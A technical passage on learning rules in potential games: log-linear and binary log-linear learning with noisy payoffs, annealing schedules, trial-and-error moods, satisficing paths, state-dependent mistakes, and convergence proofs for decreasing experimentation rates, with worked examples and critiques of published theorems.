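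A smaller c gives a faster rate as long as c stays above the depth, 0.6. As c approaches 0.6 from above, the exponent approaches 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. At c = 0.6, escapes are too slow for the pair to keep up with the stationary distribution, and the probability of (B, B) falls only as about t^(−1/2). So a c slightly above the depth is eventually better than one equal to it.

### Noisy payoffs in a mobile network

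In *Distributed Learning in Noisy-Potential Games for Resource Allocation in D2D Networks*, Ali, Coucheney and Coupechoux use binary log-linear learning with noisy payoffs. In a device-to-device (D2D) network, nearby phones send data directly to each other on channels that other phones are using to reach the base station. This saves spectrum but causes interference. Each user chooses a channel and a transmission power. Its payoff is its contribution to a network-wide objective, such as the total data rate, minus the harm it does to others on the channel. The expected payoffs therefore define a potential game, but the phones can only estimate their data rates, so the measured payoffs are noisy.

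The algorithm revises one user's action at a time.

1. The base station picks a user and a trial action at random.
2. The user plays its current action for N measurements and then the trial action for another N. Everyone else's action stays fixed.
3. The affected users report their average data rates to the base station.
4. The base station computes Δ, the user's average payoff from the current action minus that from the trial action. It selects the trial action with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ)), unless that action would break a limit on power or push some user below its minimum data rate.

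The base station has to coordinate every revision, so the rule is not payoff-based. Ali and colleagues call it distributed because only a few users report in each round and the user receives one bit in reply.

With N = 1, noise can change which profiles are stochastically stable. If the noise lies in an interval of length ℓ, the guarantee requires ℓ to be less than the gap between the two highest potentials divided by 2(|X| − 1), where |X| is the number of action profiles. In the A/B game, ℓ must be below about 0.067. With 20 users and 50 actions each, there are about 10³⁴ profiles, so no real measurement would be precise enough.

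Averaging removes this restriction. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the number of samples must satisfy

N ≥ 4σ² × [log(4/ξ) + 2/τ] / [(1 − ξ)² τ²],

where ξ is any number between 0 and 1, which the designer can choose to make N as small as possible. The payoffs are in units of the maximum potential. The formula has two requirements behind it. The average has to be accurate to within about τ, because an error of that size noticeably changes the choice probability. This accounts for the τ² in the denominator. Larger errors also have to be rarer than the rarest deliberate mistake, which has a probability of order exp(−2/τ), or else noise rather than payoffs would determine the long-run outcome. This adds the term 2/τ, and N therefore grows as 1/τ³ at low temperatures.

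Ali and colleagues simulated 5 ordinary users and 15 device-to-device users at a fixed τ of 0.01. With σ = 0.05, the formula gives about 21,000 samples for each of the two actions, so the 500 revisions in a run would take about 21 million measurements. The total data rate rose to a stable level above that of a greedy heuristic with exact channel information.

This supports the averaging but is little evidence about escaping from traps. At τ = 0.01, a user accepts a loss of 0.1 with probability about 0.00005, so a run of 500 revisions would hardly ever include one. At this temperature the algorithm is close to a pure better-reply rule, and the network may simply have had few bad traps.

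For a falling temperature, the paper proposes τ_t = 1/log(1 + t), with N growing according to the same formula. N is then small in the early rounds. With σ = 0.05, it is about 10 in round 1,000 and 66 in round one million. But the temperature falls so slowly that it would take about 10⁴³ rounds to reach the 0.01 used in the simulation.

The theorem for this schedule states that play converges to a potential maximizer with probability one. This is false, and the proof shows at most convergence in probability. In the A/B game with exact payoffs, a revising player at (A, A) tries and accepts B with probability 1/(2(t + 2)) in round t. These probabilities sum to infinity, so the pair leaves (A, A) infinitely often.

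The constant 1 in the schedule can also be too small when the potential takes negative values. If the potential is never negative, dividing it by its maximum keeps every depth at or below 1, so the constant is large enough. But the paper's own objective is always negative for fairness parameters above 1. Suppose, for example, that mismatched players in the A/B game receive −1 instead of 0. The maximum potential is still 1, but the depth of (B, B) is now 1.6. Under the proposed schedule, a pair still at (B, B) in round 10 has only about a 10 percent chance of ever reaching (A, A). The designer should therefore divide by the range of the potential rather than by its maximum.

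### Choosing c when nobody knows the depth

Hajek's condition depends on d*, which the players can't compute because they don't know the potential. Even a designer who has a formula for the potential would have to search an enormous number of paths to find d*. This matters because an underestimate can trap the players permanently. But an upper bound on d* is enough, since any c above d* also works.

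The simplest bound is the range of the potential, Φ_max − Φ_min, because no path can fall further than that. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) uses the same range to bound how long log-linear learning takes to approach its stationary distribution at a fixed β. In the A/B game the range is 1 and the true depth is 0.6. Engineers who build the payoffs from a known objective, such as the total area covered by a set of sensors, can often work out its range without knowing anything about the traps.

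In other cases the designer may know only that a change of action never changes a player's own payoff by more than R. This also bounds the depth. Suppose the n players switch one by one from their actions in a trap to their actions in a potential maximizer. After k switches, the potential is at most kR below its starting value. It is also at most (n − k)R below the maximum, since only n − k switches remain. The smaller of kR and (n − k)R is at most nR/2, so the depth cannot exceed nR/2. For ten players with payoffs between 0 and 1, c = 5 is therefore safe in any potential game.

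A safe choice of the constant c can make cooling far too slow to be useful. Under τ_t = c/ln t, the inverse temperature reaches β only in round exp(cβ), so doubling c doubles the exponent.

| c | Round in which β reaches 5 | Round in which β reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20 | 400 |
| 1 | 150 | 22,000 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 5 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 5.2 × 10²¹ |

At one round per second, c = 5 takes about 2,300 years to reach β = 5. For this reason, users of simulated annealing commonly relax the convergence conditions and give up the guarantee. The earlier table for the A/B game suggests that setting c slightly too low need not be disastrous. With c = 0.5, a pair still at (B, B) in round 10 has a 79 percent chance of getting out, and traps no deeper than 0.5 would pose no lasting problem.

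A designer who can run trials beforehand can also estimate the depth. At a fixed temperature, the average time to escape a trap grows roughly as exp(depth × β), so escape times at two values of β are enough to estimate it. In the A/B game, the pair took 43 rounds to get from (B, B) to (A, A) at β = 5 and 810 rounds at β = 10. The estimated depth is ln(810/43)/5, or about 0.59.

The return trip from (A, A) took 307 and 44,000 rounds, which gives an estimate of about 0.99. If the designer cannot tell which of the two profiles is better, the larger estimate is safest, although according to the table above the players then take about 55 times as long to reach β = 10. The method also misses any trap that the trial runs never visit, and deep traps take a long time to measure because the runs must wait for the players to leave them.

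## Letting a player's situation decide how much it experiments

An experimentation rate that depends only on the round number is the same at (A, A) as at (B, B), so the players give up payoff at the good outcome to keep searching at the bad one. State-dependent experimentation is meant to avoid this by having a player experiment often when its situation is poor and rarely when it is good. Log-linear learning already does this to some extent, because players make errors less often when those errors lose them more payoff, but other rules make experimentation depend much more strongly on the player's situation.

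The player has to judge its situation from what it can observe, which is difficult. At (B, B), a player receives 0.6 in every round and cannot tell from these payoffs that a payoff of 1 is available.

### Moods in trial-and-error learning

Young's trial-and-error rule gives each player a baseline action, a baseline payoff and one of four moods. As under simple experimentation, a content player tries another action with probability ε and, if that action yields a higher payoff than the baseline, adopts the action and its payoff as the new baseline. Watchful and hopeful players always play their baseline action. The table gives the next mood of a player that has just played its baseline action.

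| Current mood | Payoff below baseline | Payoff equal to baseline | Payoff above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Watchful | Content | Hopeful |
| Watchful | Discontent | Content | Hopeful |
| Hopeful | Watchful | Content | Content, with the higher payoff as its new baseline |

A discontent player draws an action uniformly at random in every round. After each round it becomes content with probability φ, and the action it just played and the payoff it just received become its baselines. The probability φ can depend on the new payoff and the old baseline payoff but must stay within fixed limits strictly between 0 and 1.

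The watchful mood protects players from each other's experiments. Under simple experimentation, a single experiment by one player lowers another player's stored payoff. With the watchful mood, a content player gives up its baselines only if its payoff stays low for two rounds in a row.

Young's theorem requires at least one pure equilibrium and interdependence, which means that at every profile, any group of players that excludes someone can change the payoff of at least one outsider. Games without payoff ties are always interdependent. The game does not have to be weakly acyclic. If both requirements hold, then for any share below 1, the players spend at least that share of rounds at a pure equilibrium in the long run when ε is small enough.

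A game from *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning*, by Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, shows what state-dependent experimentation adds. The row player chooses T, M or D, and the column player chooses L, C or R. Both receive 9 at (T, L), and both receive 0 if only one of T and L is played. In the other four profiles, one player receives 2 and the other receives 1. The row player receives 2 at (M, C) and (D, R), and the column player receives 2 at (M, R) and (D, C).

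The only pure equilibrium is (T, L), but better replies from (M, C) cycle forever through the four profiles that contain neither T nor L. Under simple experimentation, the players leave this cycle only if one tries T and the other tries L in the same round.

Under trial-and-error learning, a single experiment can be enough to move play from (M, C) to (T, L). Suppose the column player tries R at (M, C), receives 2 and adopts it. The row player's payoff drops from 2 to 1 and stays there, so the row player becomes watchful and then discontent. It now plays at random, and if it plays T twice in a row, the column player receives 0 twice and becomes discontent too. Both then play at random until they become content again, which may happen at (T, L). Interdependence allows discontent to spread this way from one player to all the others.

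Leaving an equilibrium takes at least two experiments, as under simple experimentation, but the rule does not favour good equilibria over bad ones. In the A/B game, a pair can leave (B, B) in two ways. Both players can try A at once, with probability ε², or one player can try A in two successive rounds and so make its partner discontent, with probability 2ε². Only the second route works at (A, A), because trying B together yields less than the baseline. If φ is always 1/2, about 38 percent of episodes of discontent end at the other equilibrium. The pair therefore spends about 70 percent of its time at (A, A) and 30 percent at (B, B), however small ε is.

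The exact payoff comparisons also make the rule fragile in large groups. With as many experiments as in the 1,000-driver simulation, payoffs would change for several rounds in a row all the time, and drivers would become discontent for no good reason. Noise in the payoffs has the same effect.

### Making moods select efficient outcomes

*Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2012) keeps the four moods but makes acceptance probabilities log-linear in payoffs. A content player that finds an improvement adopts it only with probability ε^G, where G decreases linearly with the gain. A discontent player becomes content with probability ε^F, where F decreases linearly with its current payoff. With n players, F must lie between 0 and 1/(2n), and G between 0 and 1/2.

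These limits keep equilibria more stable than other profiles. Leaving an equilibrium has resistance 2, while leaving any other profile has resistance 1 + G, which is less than 1.5. If everyone is discontent, the resistance of settling on a profile is the sum of the players' values of F, which is below 1/2 and smallest where the total payoff is highest. In almost every game with a pure equilibrium, the rule therefore selects a pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff. If there is no pure equilibrium, the long-run probability of a profile depends on its total payoff and on the largest gain any player could make by deviating alone.

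The selection is weak at practical experimentation rates. Suppose that in the A/B game F = 0.24 − 0.2u for a payoff u, and G = 0.4 − 0.2Δ for a gain Δ. The resistance of settling is 0.08 at (A, A) and 0.24 at (B, B), so the ratio of their long-run probabilities grows only as ε^(−0.16). Ignoring constant factors, (A, A) becomes ten times as likely as (B, B) when ε is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, the two players would stay at either one for more than 10¹² rounds.

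In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2014) drop the requirement that the outcome be an equilibrium. Under their rule, a player has only two possible moods. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

1. A content player tries another action with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of players. A discontent player draws an action at random.
2. A content player that repeats its baseline action and receives its baseline payoff stays content.
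3. In every other case, the player takes its latest action and payoff as its baselines. It is then content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is that payoff, and discontent otherwise.

A player usually becomes discontent even when it has just found an improvement, so leaving any settled profile has the same resistance, c. The resistance of settling on a profile is the sum of 1 − u over the players, where u is a player's payoff. In an interdependent game, only profiles with the highest total payoff are therefore stochastically stable.

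In the earlier game with two cameras, Pradelski and Young's rule selects sharing the more valuable point, which is the only pure equilibrium, while Marden, Young and Pao's rule selects splitting up, which gives a higher total payoff.

Halving the payoffs keeps them below 1. With c = 2 and ε = 0.01, the cameras are split up for roughly 80 percent of their settled time, and each settled period lasts about 5,000 rounds. Cutting ε to 0.0001 raises the share to about 92 percent but lengthens each period to about 50 million rounds. A content player experiments so rarely that the loss is negligible, but a pair that settles on a poor arrangement also stays in it for a very long time.

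### Aspirations and noisy payoffs

Chasparis replaces moods with an aspiration level, a slow running average of a player's own payoffs. Each player also keeps a mixed strategy, which gives the probability of each action.

1. With probability 1 − λ the player draws an action from its mixed strategy, and with probability λ it draws one uniformly at random.
2. It receives a payoff u and compares it with its aspiration level ρ.
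3. It increases the probability of the action it played, by a fraction sφ of the distance to 1, where s is a step size. If u is at least ρ, then φ = u. Otherwise φ is the larger of u − ζ(ρ − u) and a small positive number h.
4. It moves ρ towards u by a much smaller fraction.

The experimentation rate λ is fixed, so satisfaction controls how much the player learns from an action rather than how often it experiments. The player changes its behaviour gradually, so one lucky payoff has little effect, and the players need no synchronised exploration phases.

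The convergence theorem covers weakly acyclic games with positive payoffs and small, bounded noise. It also requires that a player lose payoff whenever it moves alone from an equilibrium to a profile that is not an equilibrium. When λ goes to zero first, then s and finally h, only pure equilibria are stochastically stable. Which of them are stable depends on the better-reply paths that lead to them. Each step adds 1 divided by the moving player's resulting payoff to a path's resistance, so short paths with high payoffs favour the equilibria they lead to. The stable equilibria need not be the ones with the highest payoffs.

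Chasparis tests the rule in a game where both players receive 5 at (A, A) and 4 at (B, B). If they choose different actions, the player on A receives 1 and the player on B receives 3, which makes (B, B) risk-dominant. In the simulations, players using an earlier version of the rule without aspirations rarely played (A, A). With aspirations, the share of rounds at (A, A) approached 1 as the runs got longer.

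The simulation probably succeeded for a different reason than the one given in the theorem. With the simulation's settings of s = 0.06 and h = λ = 0.04, the paper's approximation implies that a single disappointing trial leads to a lasting change of action with probability of about 10⁻²⁹⁸. But both players draw A at random in the same round with probability 0.0004. Each then receives 5, which is above its aspiration, and its probability of playing A jumps from nearly 0 to about 0.3. A joint trial of B at (A, A) gives each player 4, which disappoints both and has almost no effect. Joint trials play no role in the theorem because λ goes to zero first, but at λ = 0.04 they are far more likely than single trials to move the players away from (B, B).

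### Experimenting only when a better action exists

A player that knows whether it is playing a best reply can use a stricter test of satisfaction. Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues define a satisficing path as one in which every player already playing a best reply keeps its action, while the others may switch to any action, including one with a lower payoff. A path in which these other players switch only to better replies is therefore also a satisficing path.

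Those losses matter in the game with payoffs of 9 at (T, L). At (M, C), the row player is satisfied with 2, while the column player receives 1 and could get 2 from R. If the column player switches to L instead, both receive 0. Neither player is then best-responding, so both may switch, and they can reach the equilibrium if the row player picks T and the column player keeps L. The pair needs 24 revisions on average to get from (M, C) to (T, L) if every dissatisfied player draws uniformly from its three actions, whereas players that accept only improvements never get there.

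Yongacoglu and colleagues call a game generalized weakly acyclic if a satisficing path leads from every profile to a pure equilibrium. They prove that these are exactly the games in which random draws by dissatisfied players reach a pure equilibrium with probability one from every starting profile. A two-player game qualifies if it has a pure equilibrium that is strict for at least one player.

Ties between payoffs can block every path to an equilibrium. In one example, each player receives 1 at (T, L), but the row player also receives 1 from M or D when the column player plays L. From a profile without T or L, the column player can still move to L, but because of the tie this doesn't leave the row player dissatisfied, so the row player never moves to T. With three players, even a strict equilibrium may be unreachable. In another example, all three players receive 9 at the only pure equilibrium,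 but no path leads there from a profile where exactly two players are satisfied, because whenever the third becomes satisfied, exactly one of the others becomes dissatisfied.

Satisfied players do not experiment, so experimentation causes no permanent loss once players reach an equilibrium. But two players at (B, B) are also satisfied, so they stay there forever. Satisficing does not help players choose among equilibria, although it lets them find one in more games.

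A player may have to experiment to learn whether it is best-responding. Yongacoglu and colleagues therefore also give a learning version with a fixed experimentation rate and long exploration phases, as in sample experimentation. At the end of a phase, a player whose baseline looks nearly optimal keeps it, and any other player may switch at random. If the phases grow without limit and the rate is small enough, the probability that the baselines form an equilibrium goes to one. Being satisfied stops a player from changing its baseline but not from experimenting, so players still lose payoff to experiments in every phase.

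There are no such exceptions when players can use mixed strategies. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proves that every finite game has a satisficing path from any starting point to a Nash equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. The path constructed in the proof first makes as many players dissatisfied as possible, then moves the dissatisfied players to an equilibrium in one step.

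In one simple game, the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ. At (heads, heads), the first player is satisfied and the second is not. If the second player switches to playing tails 60 percent of the time, the first would prefer tails, while the second would do better by always playing tails. Both are then dissatisfied, so both may switch to playing heads and tails equally often, which is the equilibrium.

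The theorem establishes that such a path exists but gives no practical way to follow it. There are infinitely many mixed strategies, so a player that draws one at random has zero probability of choosing exactly equal odds. A version in which players also keep strategies that are nearly optimal would solve this problem, but it is known to work only in two-player games and symmetric games.

### Varying how often players revise

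A player's situation can also determine how often it reconsiders its action. In Hasanbeig and Pavel's partial-synchronous binary log-linear learning, each player independently reconsiders its action with a probability that depends on that action. Players that reconsider compare their current action with one trial action, as under the ordinary binary rule.

Suppose that only one player revises at a time and that, in the A/B game, players on A revise half as often as players on B. The long-run weight of a profile then doubles for each player on A. At β = 5, the share of (A, A) rises from 0.87 to 0.96, and a pair at (B, B) still leaves as quickly as before. If the designer mistakenly slows down players on B instead, the share falls to 0.64. As β grows, the exponential terms outweigh these factors, so revision probabilities that stay between fixed positive limits do not change which profiles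 are stochastically stable.

Simultaneous revisions are more dangerous. Suppose two players always receive the same payoff, given by this table.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the players move one at a time, leaving (A, A) for (C, C) has resistance 0.5 and the return trip has resistance 0.3, so only (A, A) is stochastically stable. If both revise together at (A, A), each expects to lose only 0.1 by switching to B. Their joint move to (B, B), where the payoff is 0, has resistance 0.2, and they can then reach (C, C) through moves that improve their payoffs. The lowest resistance of any path out of (C, C) is still 0.3, so (C, C) is now the only stochastically stable profile, even though it is worse than (A, A).

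Besides the binary rule's two reachability conditions, Hasanbeig and Pavel's theorem therefore requires that every revision probability lie strictly between 0 and 1, and that the game satisfy a condition that stops joint moves from opening shortcuts like this one. The potential maximizers are then the stochastically stable profiles, as under the ordinary binary rule.

*Priority Based Synchronization for Faster Learning in Games* (Koochakzadeh and Yazıcıoğlu, 2022) restricts which players may move together, rather than restricting the game. Each player that wants to change its action draws a random priority, though with some fixed probability it sits out the round. It moves only if its priority is higher than that of every player whose payoffs or available actions it can affect, and every player who can affect its own. Robots far apart can then move in the same round, while neighbours take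 turns. This keeps the stochastically stable profiles of the one-at-a-time rule, and it sped up learning in a simulation of area coverage. However, the players have to exchange their priorities, and only one can move at a time if everyone affects everyone else.

### Clocks for large populations

Shah and Shin's revision clock stops evenly split profiles from dominating large symmetric games. *Fast Convergence in Semi-Anonymous Potential Games* (Borowski and Marden, 2015) extends the clock to n players divided into m populations. Members of a population have the same actions, and payoffs depend only on how many members of each population choose each action. Player i revises at random times at rate αn/zᵢ, where α is a constant and zᵢ is the number of players in its population who use its current action. At each revision, the player makes an ordinary log-linear choice.

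If 90 players use one action and 10 use another, each of the 10 revises nine times as often as each of the 90, so both groups have the same total revision rate, αn. The number of profiles that produce a set of counts then no longer affects its long-run probability, which is proportional to exp(βΦ). In the earlier example, where the potential is the share of players using the first action, an average share of 90 percent requires β ≈ 10 for either 100 or 1,000 players, compared with about 220 and 2,200, respectively, under standard log-linear learning.

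Dividing players into several populations can create bad equilibria that a single population would not have. Suppose 100 players share three resources. With k users, the resources are worth 2k, the smaller of 3k and 150, and k, respectively. Each player receives what it adds to the total. If everyone can use any resource, the only equilibrium puts 50 players on the first and 50 on the second, for a total of 250. Now suppose half the players can use only the first two resources and the other half only the last two. The best outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is one with 50 players on the second resource and 50 on the third, for a total of 200. To improve on it, some player must first accept a loss of 1. For example, if a player loses 1 by moving from the second resource to the first, a player from the other population can then take its place and gain 2.

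Borowski and Marden prove that the expected potential comes within a chosen tolerance of its maximum in a time that grows as n log log n, which is roughly linear in n. Their proof requires that the numbers of populations and actions stay fixed, that the potential change smoothly with the players' shares, and that the populations not be too small. As in Shah and Shin's result, this is time on the players' clocks, not a count of revisions. A related theorem covers the case where players slowly enter and leave.

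The bound grows exponentially with the number of populations and actions, and its constants are very large. In the three-resource example, with the potential scaled to a maximum of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires β ≈ 840, and the time bound contains a factor of e^(3β), about 10¹⁰⁹⁶. Borowski and Marden note that a much smaller β is often enough. The rule also requires each player to know how many others in its population share its action, so it is not payoff-based.

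### How state-dependent mistakes can select any equilibrium

State-dependent rates can also favour a bad outcome. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) proves that suitable mistake rates can make essentially any strict equilibrium the long-run outcome. Stochastic stability therefore predicts little unless the model restricts how the rates vary from state to state.

In the A/B game, suppose one player revises at a time and normally plays a best reply, but makes a mistake with probability ε at (A, A) and ε² at (B, B). The pair then leaves (A, A) 1/ε times as often as it leaves (B, B), and from a mismatched profile it is equally likely to move to either equilibrium. At ε = 0.01 the pair spends about 99 percent of its time at (B, B). As ε goes to zero, only (B, B) is stochastically stable, even though it has the lower payoff and is not risk-dominant.

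The same method works in the population of 100 players, where it takes 38 mistakes to move from B to A and 63 to move back. If the mistake probability is ε² whenever B is the best reply and ε otherwise, the resistances become 76 and 63, and the population settles on B. The exponent has to change, because if mistakes at B were only half as frequent as at A, the resistances would stay at 38 and 63, and A would still be the only stochastically stable convention.

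Van Damme and Weibull (2002) reply in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* that mistake rates should not be arbitrary. In their model, players can make mistakes less likely through effort, so they take more care when a mistake would lower their payoff more. With these mistake rates, the risk-dominant equilibrium is again the long-run outcome in the population model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), and Young's (1993) results also hold under some regularity conditions.

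A simple calculation shows how control costs restrict the rates. Let a mistake cost a player ℓ, and let the player choose its probability p to minimise

pℓ + δ c(p),

where c(p) is the effort needed to keep the probability at p and δ scales the cost of effort. If c(p) = −ln p, the best choice is p = δ/ℓ. In the A/B game this gives δ at (A, A) and about 1.67δ at (B, B). Both have the same exponent, so neither equilibrium disappears, and the pair spends about 62.5 percent of its time at (A, A) however small δ is.

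If instead c(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the odds of a mistake are exp(−ℓ/δ). This is log-linear learning with temperature δ, and it selects (A, A). For a single pair, the form of the cost therefore determines whether the better equilibrium is the only one selected. In the population of 100, the process selects A under both costs.

The reply is about people who would rather avoid mistakes. Engineers can program any rates they like, so Bergin and Lipman's warning still applies to them. In the two rules for efficient outcomes, the exponent of ε depends on a player's payoff by design. An engineer who lets the rate depend on something else, such as the current action or the time since the last improvement, must recalculate the resistance of leaving each equilibrium before relying on a theorem proved for a uniform rate.

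## Proving that a schedule converges

A convergence proof for a decreasing schedule usually has two stages. The first treats the experimentation rate as fixed and finds the stochastically stable states. The second shows that play under the falling rate ends up in the same states. The steps below can be used to build such a proof or check a published one.

### The steps for a fixed rate

1. Choose a state that contains everything the rule uses. For PIPIP, the rule by Goto and colleagues in which players sometimes keep a worse action, the state is the last two action profiles.
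2. Show that for every small positive ε the chain is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that it can get from any state to any other. Aperiodic means that it can return to a state at irregular intervals, rather than only, say, in every second round.
3. Show that each transition probability approaches its value in the unperturbed chain as ε goes to zero, and that it shrinks like a constant times a power of ε. That power is the resistance.
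4. Set ε to zero and find the recurrent classes. These are the sets of states that the chain never leaves once inside, and within which it keeps visiting every state.
5. Compare the minimum-resistance trees of the recurrent classes.

Step 2 guarantees a single stationary distribution for each ε. The step fails if, for example, a robot can enter a square that it can never leave. Aperiodicity is usually easy to prove, because an irreducible chain is aperiodic if it has at least one state where it can stay for a round.

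Step 5 uses trees that connect the classes. Each tree has one class as its root and one arrow out of every other class, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. An arrow's resistance is the lowest resistance of any path from the class where it starts to the class where it ends, and a tree's resistance is the sum of its arrows' resistances. The stochastically stable states are those in the root classes of the trees with the lowest resistance.

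Under log-linear learning, with ε = exp(−β), the A/B game has only two recurrent classes, (A, A) and (B, B), so each tree has a single arrow. Including the mismatched profiles makes the method easier to follow and doesn't change the result, because players can leave these profiles with zero resistance.

| Root | Arrows in the cheapest tree | Total resistance |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | (B, B) to (A, B): 0.6; both mismatched profiles to (A, A): 0 | 0.6 |
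| (B, B) | (A, A) to (A, B): 1; both mismatched profiles to (B, B): 0 | 1 |
| (A, B) | (A, A) to (A, B): 1; (B, B) to (A, B): 0.6; (B, A) to (A, A): 0 | 1.6 |

The tree for (B, A) also has a total of 1.6. (A, A) has the lowest total, so it is the only stochastically stable state. For small ε, the long-run probability of each state is proportional to ε raised to its total. The ratio of the probability of (A, A) to that of (B, B) is therefore ε^(−0.4), or exp(0.4β), as in the exact formula.

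Ten classes already allow 100 million trees for each root, so a general proof cannot compare them all. It usually starts from the tree with the lowest total resistance among those with an unwanted root, rewires it to have a wanted root, and shows that the total falls. Marden and colleagues do this for simple experimentation. They suppose that the tree with the lowest total resistance has its root at a profile that is not an equilibrium, with every stored payoff up to date. A better-reply path leads from there to an equilibrium, and each step takes one experiment. They add an arrow of resistance 1 for each step and remove the old arrows out of the states that the path reaches.

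There are as many old arrows as new ones, and each old one had a resistance of at least 1, because players leave a settled state only by experimenting. Removing the old arrow out of the equilibrium saves more than 1. Either its resistance was at least 2, or its resistance was 1 and it led to a state where some stored payoffs are temporarily wrong. In the second case, the next arrow also had a resistance of at least 1, and a zero-resistance arrow back to the equilibrium can replace it. The new tree therefore has strictly lower total resistance, which contradicts the assumption.

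### An error in the PIPIP comparison

Goto and colleagues start from the minimum-weight tree rooted at a profile that does not maximise the potential. They reverse the path from a maximiser to this root, which lowers the tree's total weight by the difference in potential. This calculation is correct if every arrow on the path changes only one player's action. They argue that the minimum-weight tree contains only such arrows, since these have weights below 2 and all others have weights of at least 2. Their argument relies on Kruskal's algorithm, which builds a minimum-weight tree by adding the lowest-weight links first. But Kruskal's algorithm is for links that have the same weight in both directions, and here the weights depend on direction.

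The theorem itself fails in some games that meet its conditions. Suppose four players each choose A or B, and the potential depends on how many choose A.

| Players on A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each player receives the potential plus a bonus of 2 for every other player who plays B. The bonus doesn't depend on the player's own action, so this is a potential game, and a player who changes action alone never changes their own payoff by more than 0.9. Including each action twice gives the players as many actions as the theorem requires.

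When all four play A, each receives 1.8. If two players try B in the same round, the potential drops to 0, but each of the two receives a bonus of 2 from the other, so both keep B. This move has resistance 2. The other two can then switch to B one at a time, and each gains.

Moving back from B to A is harder. If two players leave B together, their payoffs drop from 7.5 to 4 and they return to B, so the players have to switch to A one at a time. The first two to switch must each accept a loss of 0.75, so each of their moves has resistance 1.75.

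Every transition out of a settled profile has a resistance of at least 1, so only the excess over 1 matters in comparing the trees. The excess is 1 from A to B and 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 from B to A. Everyone playing B is therefore the only stochastically stable outcome, up to the choice of copies, even though everyone playing A has the highest potential.

Scaling the payoffs down even more repairs the proof. If the potential varies by less than 1 over the whole game, a chain of single-player moves with lower resistance can always replace a joint move. Halving the payoffs is enough in this example. But selection becomes slower, because smaller differences in potential make the long-run probabilities less sensitive to ε.

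### Three conditions for a falling rate

When the exploration rate changes over time, so do the transition probabilities, and the process is a time-inhomogeneous Markov chain. Such a chain is weakly ergodic if the influence of any earlier state disappears over time. It is strongly ergodic if its distribution also converges to a single limit, whatever the starting state and starting round.

The two properties are equivalent when transition probabilities are constant, but in general a chain's distribution can stop depending on its starting state without converging. Suppose two players in the A/B game use log-linear learning and alternate between β = 1 and β = 5, keeping each value for longer each time. Their starting profile soon stops mattering, but the probability of (A, A) keeps moving between about 0.42 and 0.87.

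Goto and colleagues use a standard theorem that gives three conditions for strong ergodicity:

1. The chain is weakly ergodic.
2. Each round's transition matrix has a stationary distribution.
3. The total change in these distributions from round to round, added up over all states and all rounds, is finite.

The chain's distribution then converges to the limit of the stationary distributions. If ε also goes to zero, that limit puts probability only on stochastically stable states, which the tree comparison identifies.

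The first condition limits how quickly the rate can fall. Zhu and Martinez, whose proof Goto and colleagues follow, check it by dividing time into blocks of rounds. For any two states at the start of a block, they compare the resulting distributions at its end. If one starting state leads to two states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and another leads to the same two with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, the distributions overlap by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Each block has a smallest overlap over all pairs of starting states, and the chain is weakly ergodic exactly when the blocks can be chosen so that these smallest overlaps have an infinite sum. Two copies of the process can be made to meet in each block with a probability equal to their overlap, so an infinite sum ensures that they eventually meet.

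The PIPIP schedule comes from a lower bound on this overlap. Let n be the number of players, C the largest number of actions within reach of any player, and D the largest number of moves a player may need between two actions.

1. When ε is small, a player makes any particular allowed move with probability at least ε/(C − 1), so all n players make particular moves with probability at least [ε/(C − 1)]^n.
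2. The players can reach any profile in D rounds. The state contains two successive profiles, so they need one more round to produce the second.
3. The chain can therefore get from any state to any other in D + 1 rounds, with probability of order at least ε^(n(D+1)).
4. Setting ε(t) = t^(−1/(n(D+1))) makes this bound a constant times 1/t. The blocks start D + 1 rounds apart, so the sum over blocks is a constant times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

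Zhu and Martinez use the rate at the start of each block, which is slightly too high for a lower bound. Using the rate at the end of each block instead gives the same conclusion.

Step 1 has a more serious problem in PIPIP. A player keeps a worse action with probability of order ε^Δ, where Δ is the loss, so the bound requires Δ to be below 1. The theorem limits only the changes caused by one player moving alone, and a player can lose more when several players move at once. It is safest to scale the payoffs so that each player's payoff and the potential both vary by less than 1 over the whole game.

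The second condition holds as long as ε stays positive, because the chain is then irreducible, and an irreducible chain on finitely many states always has a stationary distribution.

The third condition rules out schedules that oscillate too much. Zhu and Martinez show that each stationary probability is a ratio of two polynomials in ε, which can switch between rising and falling only finitely many times. Once ε is small enough, each probability therefore moves in one direction. If ε then keeps falling, the remaining changes in the probabilities add up to at most 2. Under PIPIP the powers of ε need not be whole numbers, but the same argument works.

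Log-linear learning in the A/B game behaves this way. As β rises from 0, the stationary probability of (B, B) rises from 0.25 to about 0.28 and then falls to zero. The absolute changes in the stationary probabilities of all four profiles add up to about 1.56, however slowly β rises, as long as it never falls.

An oscillating experimentation rate can change the outcome even when it goes to zero slowly. Under Young's trial-and-error rule, in which players have moods, a pair spends about 70 percent of its time at (A, A) for any small fixed ε. Now suppose the rate is a in even rounds and a² in odd rounds, where a slowly goes to zero. To leave (A, A), one player must experiment in two successive rounds, which has probability of order a × a² = a³. The pair can leave (B, B) if both players try A in the same even round, which has probability a². At a = 0.01, the pair spends about 98.5 percent of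 its time at (A, A), and this share goes to 100 percent as a falls. A fixed-rate analysis would therefore give the wrong limit, although the oscillation helps in this case.

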